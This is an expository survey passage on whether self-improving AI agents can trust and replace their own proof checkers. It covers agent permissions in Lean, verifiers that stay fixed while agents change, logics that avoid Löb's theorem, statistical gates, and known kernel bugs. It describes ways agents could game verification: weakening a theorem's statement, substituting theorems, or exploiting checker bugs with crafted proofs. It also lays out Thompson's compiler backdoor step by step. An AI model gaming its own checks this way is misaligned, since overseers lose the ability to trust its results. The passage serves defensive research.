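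Agents can write Lean programs and use them as new tools. Each program must declare the kinds of access it needs and receives only access that its author already has. Eisenach and colleagues prove that an accepted program directly names only permitted operations. They offer only arguments and tests for the broader claim that a malicious program cannot escape these limits.

L3M's rules do not let an ordinary agent change the Lean kernel or the permission checks while it runs, but an agent may receive permission to edit L3M's source code. Although a change that breaks a theorem will not compile, an agent could weaken the theorem's statement and prove the weaker version. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that the specification and the evaluation criteria be controlled by someone other than the agent improving the code.

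They also measured how much less work agents completed under tighter permissions, using 37 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark with three attempts at each. The success rate was 27.0% when tools were limited to actions that L3M could undo or whose reach it had bounded in advance, and 41.7% when agents had a command shell and no review of its use.

### A fixed verifier around a changing agent

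*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that use a language model to write Lean proofs. The agents can rewrite almost everything, including their own prompts, tools and methods, but not the checker, a separate program that decides whether a proof counts.

That program ignores the agent's report of success and rechecks the proof with a trusted copy of Lean. It rejects the placeholders that Lean allows for unfinished proofs. It also rejects extra top-level commands, which an agent could use to substitute an unrelated theorem.

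After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 problems held back for testing, up from 12.7% for the original agent. This was a single run, and progress was uneven. An agent selected from the ninth generation solved only 11.9%. The fixed checker keeps the standard for a valid proof the same, but it does not guarantee that each new agent is better than the last.

A checker that never changes also keeps its bugs. Li and colleagues used version 4.30.0 of Lean, and Eisenach and colleagues used 4.32.0, so neither project had the kernel soundness fixes in 4.33.0. The agents in Li's experiment cannot install those fixes. Somebody outside the experiment would have to update Lean and then recheck the proofs that the older version had accepted.

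## Logics and acceptance rules that avoid Löb's theorem

One-way updates avoid Löb's theorem because they never require a system to certify reasoning as strong as its own. Other proposals do aim for this, but give up something the theorem assumes. Dan Willard weakened the arithmetic, and Nik Weaver weakened the conclusion an agent must reach before it acts. Researchers associated with MIRI replaced certainty with probability, and Statistical Gödel Machines replace proofs with test results.

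### Weaker arithmetic

In 1993 Willard published the first paper on what he called self-verifying axiom systems, which are consistent theories that can prove their own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule them out, because they contain less arithmetic than it requires.

PA proves that any two numbers have a product. Willard's theories can express that z is the product of x and y, but they do not assume that every x and y have a product. The basic operations in his language include subtraction and division, whose results are never larger than the number they start from.

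Missing products matter because a theory represents proofs as numbers. Suppose a file's code is the number whose binary digits are the file's bits. Joining two 1,000-bit files gives a 2,000-bit file, whose code is about as large as the product of the two original codes. A theory that cannot prove that every two numbers have a product therefore has no general way to prove that any two files can be joined. The usual argument for the derivability condition D2 relies on this, because it joins two proofs.

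Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, classifies theories by which operations they assume always have a result. This choice affects how much consistency a theory can affirm.

| Operations assumed always to have a result | What some such theories can affirm | What natural theories of this kind cannot affirm |
|---|---|---|
| None, not even adding 1 | Ordinary consistency | |
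| Adding 1, and addition | Consistency for semantic tableaux | Ordinary consistency |
| Adding 1, addition and multiplication | | Consistency for semantic tableaux |

The method of semantic tableaux proves a formula by breaking its negation into parts and finding contradictions among them. It lacks modus ponens, the rule that gives ψ from φ and φ → ψ, so a proof cannot establish a lemma and then use it, and may have to be vastly longer as a result. PA can prove that tableaux and ordinary proofs, which do use modus ponens, yield the same theorems, but Willard's theories are too weak to prove this. Such a theory may therefore prove that no tableau proof from its axioms leads to a contradiction without proving the same of ordinary proofs.

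These theories also prove their own consistency immediately from an axiom that Willard adds, which states that 0 = 1 cannot be derived from the other axioms together with this one. Adding such an axiom makes most theories inconsistent, so the difficult part is to show, using ordinary mathematics from outside the theory, that a particular weak theory remains consistent. Anyone who doubts the theory has no reason to believe the axiom. Willard himself compares it to an instinctive faith and grants that it is less than a full-scale proof.

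A useful checker could not easily rely on such a theory. Many of Willard's theories prove PA's theorems of the form "every number has property P", where a computation can test P, once those theorems are restated without assuming that sums and products exist. They could therefore prove that any file a translator produces from an accepted file is a valid proof, but they might be unable to prove that the translator always produces a file. Milawa's translation from Level 2 to Level 1 replaces one step with several, so the output is longer than the input. If a theory does not even assume that every number has a successor, it cannot rule out a largest number, and hence a longest possible file.

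Affirming their own consistency also doesn't give self-verifying theories the step from "accepted" to "true". T + Con(T) allows that step for claims about every number, by an argument that builds a proof from any counterexample, but a self-verifying theory may be unable to show that such a proof exists. Willard develops a limited alternative to the usual reflection principles. However, PA can already prove that a checker is faithful without affirming its own consistency, so a developer who moved to a self-verifying theory would give up a lot and gain little.

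### A weaker conclusion

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine that faces the Löbian obstacle. The machine may perform an action once it has verified φ, and an assistant that uses the same theory S reports a proof of φ. Since the machine cannot in general infer φ from □φ, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though the outcome is already known.

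Weaver shows that letting the machine act on □φ as well as on φ is not enough, because the machine might prove "φ or □φ" without proving either half. Either half would justify the action, but the machine has not proved a sentence that its rule accepts.

His solution adds a predicate Assert(φ), which means that φ has a perfect rational justification. The enlarged theory, S⁺, has axioms that include the following:

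- If φ, then Assert(φ).
- If φ → ψ and φ are both assertible, so is ψ.
- If φ(n) is assertible for each number n, then so is "for every n, φ(n)".
- Every basic axiom of S⁺ is assertible.

S⁺ leaves out the release principle, Assert(φ) → φ. It also leaves out the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", for formulas that contain Assert. A sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows why release has to go:

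1. Suppose L. Then L is not assertible.
2. By the first axiom, L is assertible. This is a contradiction, so S⁺ proves not-L.
3. With release, if L were assertible then L would hold, contrary to line 2. So L is not assertible.
4. That is equivalent to L, so S⁺ would prove both L and not-L.

Without release, the argument stops at line 2.

Weaver keeps all three derivability conditions for both provability in S⁺ and Assert, so Löb's theorem still applies to both. He instead changes the conclusion to one about assertibility. S⁺ proves, as a single sentence, that every theorem of S⁺ is assertible. The proof goes through a derivation line by line, showing that the axioms are assertible and that each inference preserves assertibility.

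To make this useful, Weaver changes the rule for acting so that whenever φ permits an action, Assert(φ) permits it too. The machine can act on its assistant's report without seeing the proof, because □φ gives Assert(φ). It can also act on "φ or □φ", since either one gives Assert(φ). It still cannot conclude φ itself and use it as a premise in ordinary arithmetic.

If S is sound, S⁺ never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that such a sentence is assertible. Consistency is not enough, because if S is the theory U, which is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, then S⁺ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the machine may do anything that 0 = 1 would permit.

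Weaver writes about agents, but his theorems would also support an update rule for checkers. The rule would require a proof of Acc′(φ) → Assert(φ) for every φ. A bridge proof would satisfy it, because everything provable in S⁺ is assertible. The rule would also approve some stronger checkers. S⁺ proves that Con(S⁺) is assertible but does not prove Con(S⁺) itself, so a checker for S⁺ could approve a replacement that adds Con(S⁺) as an axiom. If S is sound, everything the replacement accepts about ordinary arithmetic is true, but soundness is a stronger assumption than the Σ1-soundness that a chain of bridge proofs needs.

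Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder. Weaver's safest suggestion is to forbid the successor to act and use it only to find proofs. Otherwise, he lets each agent act on a proof that its goal is assertible some number of times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal will be met". Agent i needs κᵢ layers, where κᵢ is one more than κᵢ₊₁. The extra layer allows the inference from "my successor proved it" to "it is assertible". This works for any finite part of the sequence, but ordinary natural numbers can't decrease by one forever. Weaver calls the solution nonstandard and suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He assumes without proof that his results about S⁺ carry over to this setting.

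#### Giving up positive introspection

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, rejects one of the derivability conditions. He studies formal logics of knowledge and belief, in which Kφ means that an agent knows φ. The standard versions assume that an agent knows every theorem, that it knows whatever follows from what it knows, and that if it knows φ then it knows that it knows φ. These assumptions match D1, D2 and D3. Standard logics of knowledge also assume Kφ → φ, since nobody can know something false. If the agent can consider self-referential sentences, Löb's proof shows that it knows everything.

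Ahrenbach drops the counterpart of D3, called positive introspection, for both knowledge and belief. His agent can know φ without knowing that it does, which he considers more realistic. He gives a small model in which Löb's theorem fails for belief.

This is not enough for knowledge. Let φ be equivalent to "the agent does not know φ". Ahrenbach says a reflective agent should be able to consider sentences of this kind.

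1. If the agent knew φ, then φ would be true, and so the agent would not know φ.
2. The agent therefore does not know φ.
3. That is equivalent to φ, so we have proved φ.
4. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows φ. This contradicts line 2.

The derivation uses only Kφ → φ and the assumption that the agent knows every theorem, both of which Ahrenbach keeps. His axioms are consistent on their own, but adding this sentence makes them inconsistent. The derivation doesn't work for belief because his logic allows false beliefs.

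A proof checker's logic also cannot avoid D3 without weakening its arithmetic, as Willard does, because D3 holds for any theory with as much arithmetic as PA. Ahrenbach's agent would not have an automatic reason to act on a report that PA proves φ, because it would first have to know that what PA proves is true.

### Probability instead of certainty

By Tarski's theorem, a consistent theory cannot define truth for its own language. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues showed that something close is possible if sentences have probabilities. They extend the language of a consistent theory T with a symbol P for probability. They then prove that some assignment of probabilities obeys the usual laws, gives every theorem of T probability 1, and satisfies the following principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

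- If a < P(φ) < b, then the sentence "a < P(φ) < b" has probability 1.

The assignment therefore gives probability 1 to correct statements of its own probabilities to any finite precision. It need not do so for statements of their exact values, and this imprecision prevents a contradiction. Consider a sentence λ equivalent to "the probability of λ is less than 1".

1. Suppose that P(λ) is less than 1, and choose a rational number b between P(λ) and 1.
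2. By the principle, the assignment is certain that P(λ) < b, and so that P(λ) < 1.
3. That is equivalent to λ, so P(λ) = 1, contrary to line 1.
4. P(λ) must therefore be exactly 1.

But then λ is false even though the assignment gives it probability 1, so an update rule that approved every sentence with probability 1 could approve a false one. The assignment also can't be computed, or even approximated to within 1/4, when T contains enough arithmetic. It gives provable sentences probability 1 and refutable ones probability 0, so a program that approximated it that closely would separate the two, which no program can do.

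In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. The algorithm updates these probabilities at each time step as a slow search finds more proofs. Its defining condition is that, when the probabilities are treated as prices for bets, no polynomial-time betting strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one.

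One consequence is a form of self-trust. Take a sentence φ, a probability p, a current day n and a later day m. Let w be 0 if φ's probability on day m is at most p, and 1 if it exceeds p by a small chosen margin, with a steady rise in between. Let v equal w if φ is true, and 0 otherwise. The theorem states that, on day n:

- the expected value of v is at least p times the expected value of w, minus an error that shrinks to zero as n grows.

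For example, if the algorithm's current expectation of w is 0.8 for p = 0.95, its expectation of v must be at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, apart from the error. Roughly, given that its later probability for φ will be 95%, its current probability for φ is at least 95% too. The threshold must be gradual because φ may be about the algorithm's later probabilities, and a sharp threshold would bring back sentences like λ.

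This comes closer to what a self-modifying system needs, but it does not justify installing a particular change today. The theorem holds only in the limit, for sequences of sentences that a fast program can generate, and it gives no useful bound on the error on any given day. It also covers only the probabilities that the same algorithm will assign later, not those of a rewritten version. Even if the error were zero, 95% confidence would leave a 5% risk at each change. The published algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

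A related research programme tries to extend proof checking to arguments that fall short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) contrasts a proof verifier with a "heuristic estimator". The verifier gives no verdict on a claim until it receives a proof, whereas the estimator always gives a probability based on the arguments it has seen so far. The estimator treats two events as independent unless it has evidence of a connection between them.

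Christiano and his co-authors use pairs of consecutive primes to show how wrong an estimate can be when it assumes independence. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. But a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if we treat "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. A checker that relied on such an estimate might install a bad successor before a later argument corrected it. They also list six properties that a good estimator should have, and they know of no estimator that has them all.

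### Test results instead of proofs

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof of usefulness with a statistical test. The system compares each candidate version with the current one on fresh data and installs the candidate only if the results would be very unlikely for a change that brought no improvement. The aim is to keep the chance of ever installing a non-improving change below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

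Limiting each test's error to 5% would not achieve this. If 40 useless candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 87%. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a single 5% error limit among all the tests. One of their schedules limits the error of test k to 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These limits add up to less than 0.05 for any number of tests, so the chance of any mistake is also less than 0.05, provided that each test is valid.

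Later tests have smaller allowances and need more evidence. The last column below shows how many paired comparisons are enough to accept a true improvement of two percentage points at least 90% of the time. It uses Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, applied to scores between 0 and 1.

| Test | Error allowance | Budget used so far | Comparisons (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 59,000 |
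| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | 69,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 92,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 126,000 |

A failed test uses up its allowance just as a successful one does. But the amount of data required grows slowly, and the hundredth test needs only about twice as much as the first.

#### What the experiments found

The experiments give mixed support. In one, Wu and colleagues ran a program 2,000 times, and in each run it chose settings for numerical integration over 40 rounds. When the program relied on a quick screening test alone, 76.5% of the runs included at least one non-improving change. With the full method, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the program needed almost nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% limit on each test did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. At a stricter numerical tolerance, screening alone also led to no non-improving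 changes.

In simulations with noisy scores, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect. It also accepted fewer real improvements. When the larger improvements were worth 0.10, it accepted about 0.3 per run, compared with 1.3 under the ordinary limit.

The third experiment trained an image classifier and used the first two allowances in the table. The first candidate gained 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh draws, and the system installed it. The second, trained from the first, had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the test, so the system rejected it. This shows that the procedure can run, but one run with two decisions cannot measure its long-term error rate. The revised paper no longer counts several earlier results as certified improvements. Two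 of them, on image recognition and a simulated lunar lander, had lower bounds below zero in the original graphs.

#### A limit on classifiers

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* presents a limit on gates that accept or reject a change by classifying its measured features. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and tₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. If safe and unsafe changes overlap enough in their features, then tₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β for some constant C and some β below 1. If δₙ also falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, then under a mild condition on the overlap the sum of all the tₙ is finite, so the gate accepts only finitely many safe changes on average, even if it runs forever.

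The paper's main example has a single feature, which is normally distributed for both safe and unsafe changes, with means one standard deviation apart. If the δₙ may add up to 1, the best possible gate accepts about nine safe changes over 100 proposals and about 87 over a million, even if every proposal is safe. A gate that made no false acceptances and passed half of the safe changes would accept 500,000 of the million.

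The theorem does not cover every schedule. If δₙ falls as slowly as 1/(n ln² n), the total risk is still finite, but a classifier might accept infinitely many improvements. The bell-curve figures limit how quickly it could accept them.

Statistical Gödel Machines can also avoid the limit by collecting more data for later tests. The allowances in the budget above fall roughly as 1/k², a rate the theorem covers. But each test still accepts at least 90% of two-point improvements, because the growing sample separates good candidates from useless ones increasingly well, while the theorem assumes that this separation stays bounded. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for tests whose evidence is bounded in strength, and they note that for 512 observations per test the bound is far too large to predict when a system would stop improving.

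The classifier paper presents verification as the solution. Its example starts with a neural network known to be safe by some margin and accepts any change to the weights that is too small to use up that margin, given a bound on how quickly behaviour can change. In a test on the language model GPT-2, where "safe" meant that prediction quality had not fallen too far, all 50 sampled changes within the permitted distance were safe. The bound was estimated from random probes with a safety factor of five, so the test did not prove that every permitted change is safe.

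But a gate that accepts every change below a certain size is also a simple classifier. It avoids the theorem because all changes below that size are safe, contrary to the overlap assumption. A gate can avoid the theorem if it has information, such as a valid proof, that identifies some changes as certainly safe. The theorem also assumes continuous changes, such as small adjustments to a network's weights, so it does not apply directly to edits of a checker's source code.

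The larger difficulty for a proof checker is that test scores measure average performance. Suppose a new checker makes no mistakes on 25,000 randomly chosen invalid proofs. With 95% confidence, its error rate on proofs of that kind is below about 0.012%. A checker that omits the side condition on generalisation could easily pass this test and then accept the short derivation of 1 = 0. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the error accounts outside the part the system may change, and they require a separate justification for changing any of these.

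## What stays trusted after every proof is checked

All these update rules take a checker's answer at face value. But a valid proof can establish a formula that does not express the intended claim, and the program that prints "accepted" may differ from the one its developers wrote. Following a single theorem down to the hardware shows how much one acceptance depends on.

### One theorem, layer by layer

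*Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) concerns number systems formed by adding the square root of a negative whole number to the fractions. The class number of such a system is 1 if its integers factorise uniquely into primes, and larger otherwise. The main theorems come with a Lean proof. Lean's kernel rechecked them from an empty environment, along with the 123,010 definitions, theorems and other items they depend on, directly or indirectly. A tool called Comparator confirmed that the proved statements match a reference copy and that the proof uses only three axioms. nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, also accepted the proof.

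*Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) lists the Lean kernel, the axioms, and the Mathlib definitions used in the theorems' statements as part of the trusted base. The definitions have to be trusted because a symbol need not mean what its name suggests. Safe(a), for example, could be defined as 0 = 0, which is true whatever a is. The paper's own example is a faulty definition of integer multiplication.

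Ordinary definitions can also mislead. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0, so a statement with a minus sign may not mean what its author intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes 12 automatic checks, most of them for hazards like this. For a statement containing a − b, one check tries to prove that b ≤ a. Another looks for contradictory assumptions, which would make any conclusion provable. These checks find known hazards, but a person still has to judge whether a definition matches the intended idea.

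The main evidence for the axioms is Carneiro's consistency proof, which has its own assumptions and gaps. Kang and Kim note that some theorems also require Lean's logic to be sound. The evidence for the kernel's source code comes from review, testing, Carneiro's partial verification of a similar checker, and agreement with nanoda's results.

When Lean checks a proof, the computer runs machine code that a compiler produced from the kernel's C++ source. That code also uses Lean's runtime to manage memory and the GMP library for large integers. In August 2026, Lean's developers fixed a runtime fault in which a 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt memory. On machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, this could lead to a proof of False. The developers also stopped supporting older versions of GMP, whose bugs could make Lean accept incorrect results. Lean's portable Linux releases had used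 one of those versions.

Some proofs rely much more heavily on the compiler. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) concerns the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two 3×3 matrices modulo 2. One of its two formal proofs uses a Lean feature that accepts the result of a compiled program without a kernel check. In a test with a toy checker, the authors got Lean to accept a proof of False because a compiled library no longer matched the current definition. As a safeguard, they re-evaluated about 1% of the real computations without the library. In the other proof, the kernel does every check.

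The compiled program depends on the operating system, which loads the checker and its input, and on the processor. Running a check on another machine, as Davis did with Milawa's proofs, guards against random memory errors but does not expose a design fault that both machines share. In 1994, for example, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions, and every chip with the flawed design gave the same wrong answers. Candle's theorem covers machine code but assumes a formal description of the processor. Only testing and the manufacturer's verification can support the claim that a physical chip matches that description.

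### Thompson's compiler attack

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears in no source code. His target was the Unix login program. Against a proof checker, the attack would work as follows:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the proof checker, it leaves out the test for a side condition.
2. The attacker adds another change, so that when the compiler compiles itself, it inserts both changes into the result.
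3. The attacker compiles this version and installs it.
4. The attacker restores the compiler's original source.

The installed compiler now turns the clean compiler source into another corrupted compiler, and the clean checker source into a faulty checker. Anyone who reads the two source files will find nothing wrong. A formal proof about the checker's source would also remain valid, because the test is missing only from the machine code.

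#### Diverse double-compiling

In 2005, David A. Wheeler presented diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to detect this attack, and he developed the method in his 2009 dissertation. Let A be the installed binary of the suspect compiler, S the suspect compiler's source code, and B a different compiler for the same language.

1. Compile S with A and check that the result is identical to A.
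2. Compile S with B to get X. Its machine code will usually differ from A's, but it should behave as S prescribes.
3. Compile S with X to get Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If neither A nor B hides an attack, A and X follow the same source code, so they produce the same output when they compile S. That output is A in step 1 and Y in step 3, so the two files match. If A contains Thompson's changes and B does not, X is clean, so Y is also clean and differs from A.

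The method assumes that B compiles S correctly and contains no attack that S would trigger. B may be slow, and may have bugs that do not affect S. Compilation must also be deterministic, since even a timestamp in the output would cause a mismatch. The file-comparison program and the machine must work correctly too.

Under these assumptions, a match proves that A corresponds to S. Anything malicious in A must then appear in S, where a reader can look for it. The match does not show that S is correct or free of malicious code. A mismatch calls for investigation, but may have an innocent cause.

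A developer who gets a match can build the proof checker with A without worrying about an attack hidden only in the compiler's binary. How much doubt remains about B depends on how separate the two compilers are. Rust's standard compiler and the C++ compiler Clang, for instance, both use LLVM to generate machine code, so a fault in LLVM could affect both.

### When a second checker counts

Yampolskiy argues that adding independent verifiers raises our confidence in a proof but never makes the proof certain. How much our confidence rises depends on whether the verifiers make the same mistakes.

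As an invented example, suppose that a checker wrongly accepts 1,000 out of every million invalid proofs, and that we add other checkers with the same error rate. If their errors are independent, two checkers will both accept about one of the million. Now suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 errors come from a fault that all the checkers share, such as a misreading of the same rule. Let s = 0.0001 be the probability that an invalid proof triggers the shared fault, and let r ≈ 0.0009 be the probability that a checker accepts any other invalid proof because of a fault of its own. The probability that k checkers all accept is:

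- s + (1 − s)rᵏ

| Checkers that must agree | Wrongly accepted per million, independent errors | Wrongly accepted per million, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 101 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 100 |

With the shared fault, the third checker removes less than one wrong acceptance per million, while halving the shared error would remove about 50 per million. Making two checkers more different is therefore usually a better first step than adding a third of the same kind.

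Errors in separately written programs are not necessarily independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and tested each on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Lean's kernels have also shared faults. The table shows how four problems fixed in the summer of 2026 affected other checkers. Its information comes from Lean's release notes and skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which quotes the developers' account.

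| Fault in official Lean | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on nested inductive types | Not affected | Affected |
| Type comparisons that depended on earlier comparisons | Rejected both known exploits | No result reported |
| Failure to recognise some proofs as proofs | Affected | Believed not affected |
| Overflow of a counter in the runtime | Not affected | No result reported |

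Lean4Lean shared the fault in nested inductive types because Carneiro had ported that code from the official kernel. Lean4Lean is also written in Lean, so when it runs on Lean's runtime, it offers little protection against faults in that runtime.

The numerical example also assumes that nobody has chosen the proof to fool both checkers. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1. The official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it because of two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check an expression, and the old nanoda wrongly accepted that same expression. Lean's developers advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

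Even when two checkers have entirely different bugs, a hostile author can fool both with one proof that triggers a bug in each. Independent checkers still help, because the author has to find a bug in each and combine the two. In the example, though, multiplying two small error rates would badly underestimate the risk.

### Checking with several systems in 2026

*Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) describes using several proof systems for one trading platform. The main specification is in TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems. The TLA+ development can cite an equivalent theorem proved in another system, such as Coq or Lean. The build system rechecks the cited theorem after every code change and stops if the check fails. For some properties, several systems must agree.

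A TLA+ result that cites a Coq theorem adds Coq to its trusted base, so a fault in Coq could let a false claim through. If both systems must prove the same claim, a false one gets through only if both fail. In either case, people currently have to judge whether the TLA+ and Coq statements are equivalent, and Falda identifies proving this formally as the main open problem. He also expects combining Coq and Lean, whose logics have a common ancestor, to add less evidence than combining methods that work differently.

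Falda reports that the project eliminated 26 unproved assumptions about a consensus protocol in 17 hours of work. It also found four bugs in production code, including a funding charge that was too large by a factor of 10¹². Falda acknowledges that its trusted base is larger than in projects that generate running code from a verified program.

#### AI-built checkers for untrusted solvers

Tobias Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026) is about solvers, programs that decide whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. If the conditions can all hold, the solver gives an example that anyone can check. An answer of "unsatisfiable" has no such example, so Philipp's system accepts it only with a certificate that a verified checker approves. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications.

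Most certificate formats have two checkers. Isabelle generates one from a verified definition, and the other is a faster Rust program verified with Verus, which relies on the z3 solver. This means z3 helped verify the Rust checkers that check its answers. The process is not circular, because the Isabelle side, which does not rely on Verus, must also accept every certificate. The system certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 software packages, including the Rust checkers.

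Philipp no longer has to trust z3, but he still trusts:

- Isabelle's kernel and code generator, and several compilers;
- the part of Verus that interprets Rust programs, which has three known soundness bugs;
- the code that reads input files and prints verdicts;
- the specifications, and the tools that stop agents from changing them.

Philipp also tested the system by planting defects in it. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools and procedures around them failed in six places. In one test, altered output code could print that a proof was verified after the checker had rejected it. Philipp fixed all six, but the protective tools still run under the same operating-system account as the agents.

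The two checkers are also less independent than they might seem. Almost all the agents used the same AI model, and those writing the Rust checkers read the Isabelle definitions. The same misunderstanding could therefore have entered both checkers, or an AI reviewer that shared it could have missed it. For one component, the agents' own validator reported complete success while four successive AI reviews found serious errors in the specification.

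### What recorded faults would have escaped a bridge proof

A code error occurs when a checker departs from its rules. A logic error occurs when the rules allow a false conclusion. A specification error is a mismatch between the formal claim and what people need to know. A bridge proof compares a new checker with an existing logic, so it can expose code errors, but only in the code it covers. It also rules out a new rule that allows a false conclusion, unless the existing logic already allows the same conclusion.

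#### Thirteen bugs in a checker for Linux

Linux can run small user-supplied programs, called eBPF programs, inside its kernel after checking that they are safe. The check rejects some safe programs because it tracks each quantity separately. For example, a program might write n bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − n more. The check records a maximum of 800 for each of these numbers, so it calculates that the program could reach byte 1,600.

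The BCF framework lets users supply a proof that such a program is safe, and about 5,000 lines of C code inside the kernel check the proof. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports 13 bugs found while formalising this checker. The logic errors included mathematically false rewrite rules, and the code errors included faulty memory accesses and proof steps that the checker accepted without checking.

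A bridge proof would have exposed the false rules and unchecked steps if its reference logic had been the ordinary laws of arithmetic on fixed-length binary numbers. If the reference logic had included the false rules, the proof could have succeeded. The proof would have had to cover the C code to find the memory errors.

Cai and colleagues replaced the checker with Keel, which has a proof of this kind. They proved in Lean that Keel accepts a certificate only if the unsafe case is impossible, and that its C implementation makes no memory errors. On a set of 1,891 certificates, Keel accepted everything the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid certificates that the old one rejected. It was also 1.3 times as fast overall. A developer who adds a rewrite rule only has to prove that rule correct, and the proof about the checker remains valid.

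Keel's trusted base still includes the C compiler, the program that prints the C code, the formal models of C and the Linux functions it calls, and the Linux code that defines what the certificate must prove. If that Linux code defined the wrong safety condition, Keel could correctly accept a proof of it.

#### Lean and Rocq

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's July release notes. OpenAI's internal models found three more bugs, which the developers fixed in August. Two were in the kernel, and the third was the counter overflow in the runtime.

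One of the kernel bugs involved Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same formula are equal. To keep this rule consistent, the kernel must restrict how a program extracts data from a proof, but it skipped the restriction for some proofs because it failed to recognise them as proofs. A bridge proof covering this code should have exposed the mistake.

The other bug is harder to catch. When the kernel had found that x equals y and that y equals z, it recorded that x equals z, even if it could not establish this directly. The conclusion was correct, but the result of an equality check now depended on which checks the kernel had run before. Another part of the kernel relied on consistent results and could generate a faulty rule without them. A proof that every equality the kernel reported was true would not have revealed the bug. To do that, the proof would also have had to cover the generated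 rules.

The Coq project keeps a list of critical bugs, and several more recent ones have public advisories. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover guard checker accepts non-terminating fixpoint via unchecked cross-calls* describes a fault in the guard checker, Rocq's termination test. The guard checker did not check some calls between functions, so it could accept a definition that never terminates and thereby allow a proof of False. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703* dates the bug to Coq 8.20 and the fix to Rocq 9.2.0. MetaCoq's correctness theorem assumes the guard checker is correct, so proving it would not have revealed the bug.

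Another Rocq bug could leave a constraint between universes unenforced after a module closed. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* listed no fix and reported that Rocq's command for displaying a theorem's assumptions would show nothing wrong. A third bug affects only that command, which can fail to report that a proof turned off universe checking. Rocq's separate checker rejects the resulting file, according to VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking*.

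| Fault | Kind of error | Would a bridge proof have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| BCF: false rewrite rules | Logic | Yes, if the reference logic did not include them |
| BCF: unchecked proof steps | Code | Yes |
| BCF: faulty memory accesses | Code | Only if it covered the C code |
| Lean: nested inductive types | Code | Yes, if the formal rules covered these types |
| Lean: unrecognised proofs | Code | Yes |
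| Lean: order-dependent comparisons | Code | Only if it also covered the generated rules |
| Lean: counter overflow | Code, in the runtime | Only if it covered the runtime |
| Rocq: termination test | Code | Yes, if it did not assume the test was correct |
| Rocq: missing universe constraint | Code | Only if it covered what happens when a module closes |
| Rocq: incomplete list of assumptions | Code, outside the kernel | Only if the claim included the list |
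| Early HOL: faulty definition rule | Logic | No, because the rule was already in the logic |

#### Errors in what people asked for

A bridge proof does not catch specification errors, because it does not show whether a formula expresses what people need. Philipp found an example in a solver called Sundance, which ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions. It could therefore produce a valid proof that a different set of conditions from the one it was given was unsatisfiable. To catch this, a checker has to read the original problem itself and confirm that the proof is about that problem.

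A specification can also leave out something important. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file-compression library with Lean proofs that its main functions are correct. *Who Watches the Watchers* (kirancodes.me) reports that testing found two bugs, both outside the verified code. One involved behaviour that the specification did not cover and could make the program unavailable. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime.

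In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean marking a very short "proof" of that theorem as correct. The formula was right. The bug was in a low-level function for extracting part of a string, not in the kernel, so a proof about the kernel alone would not have revealed it.
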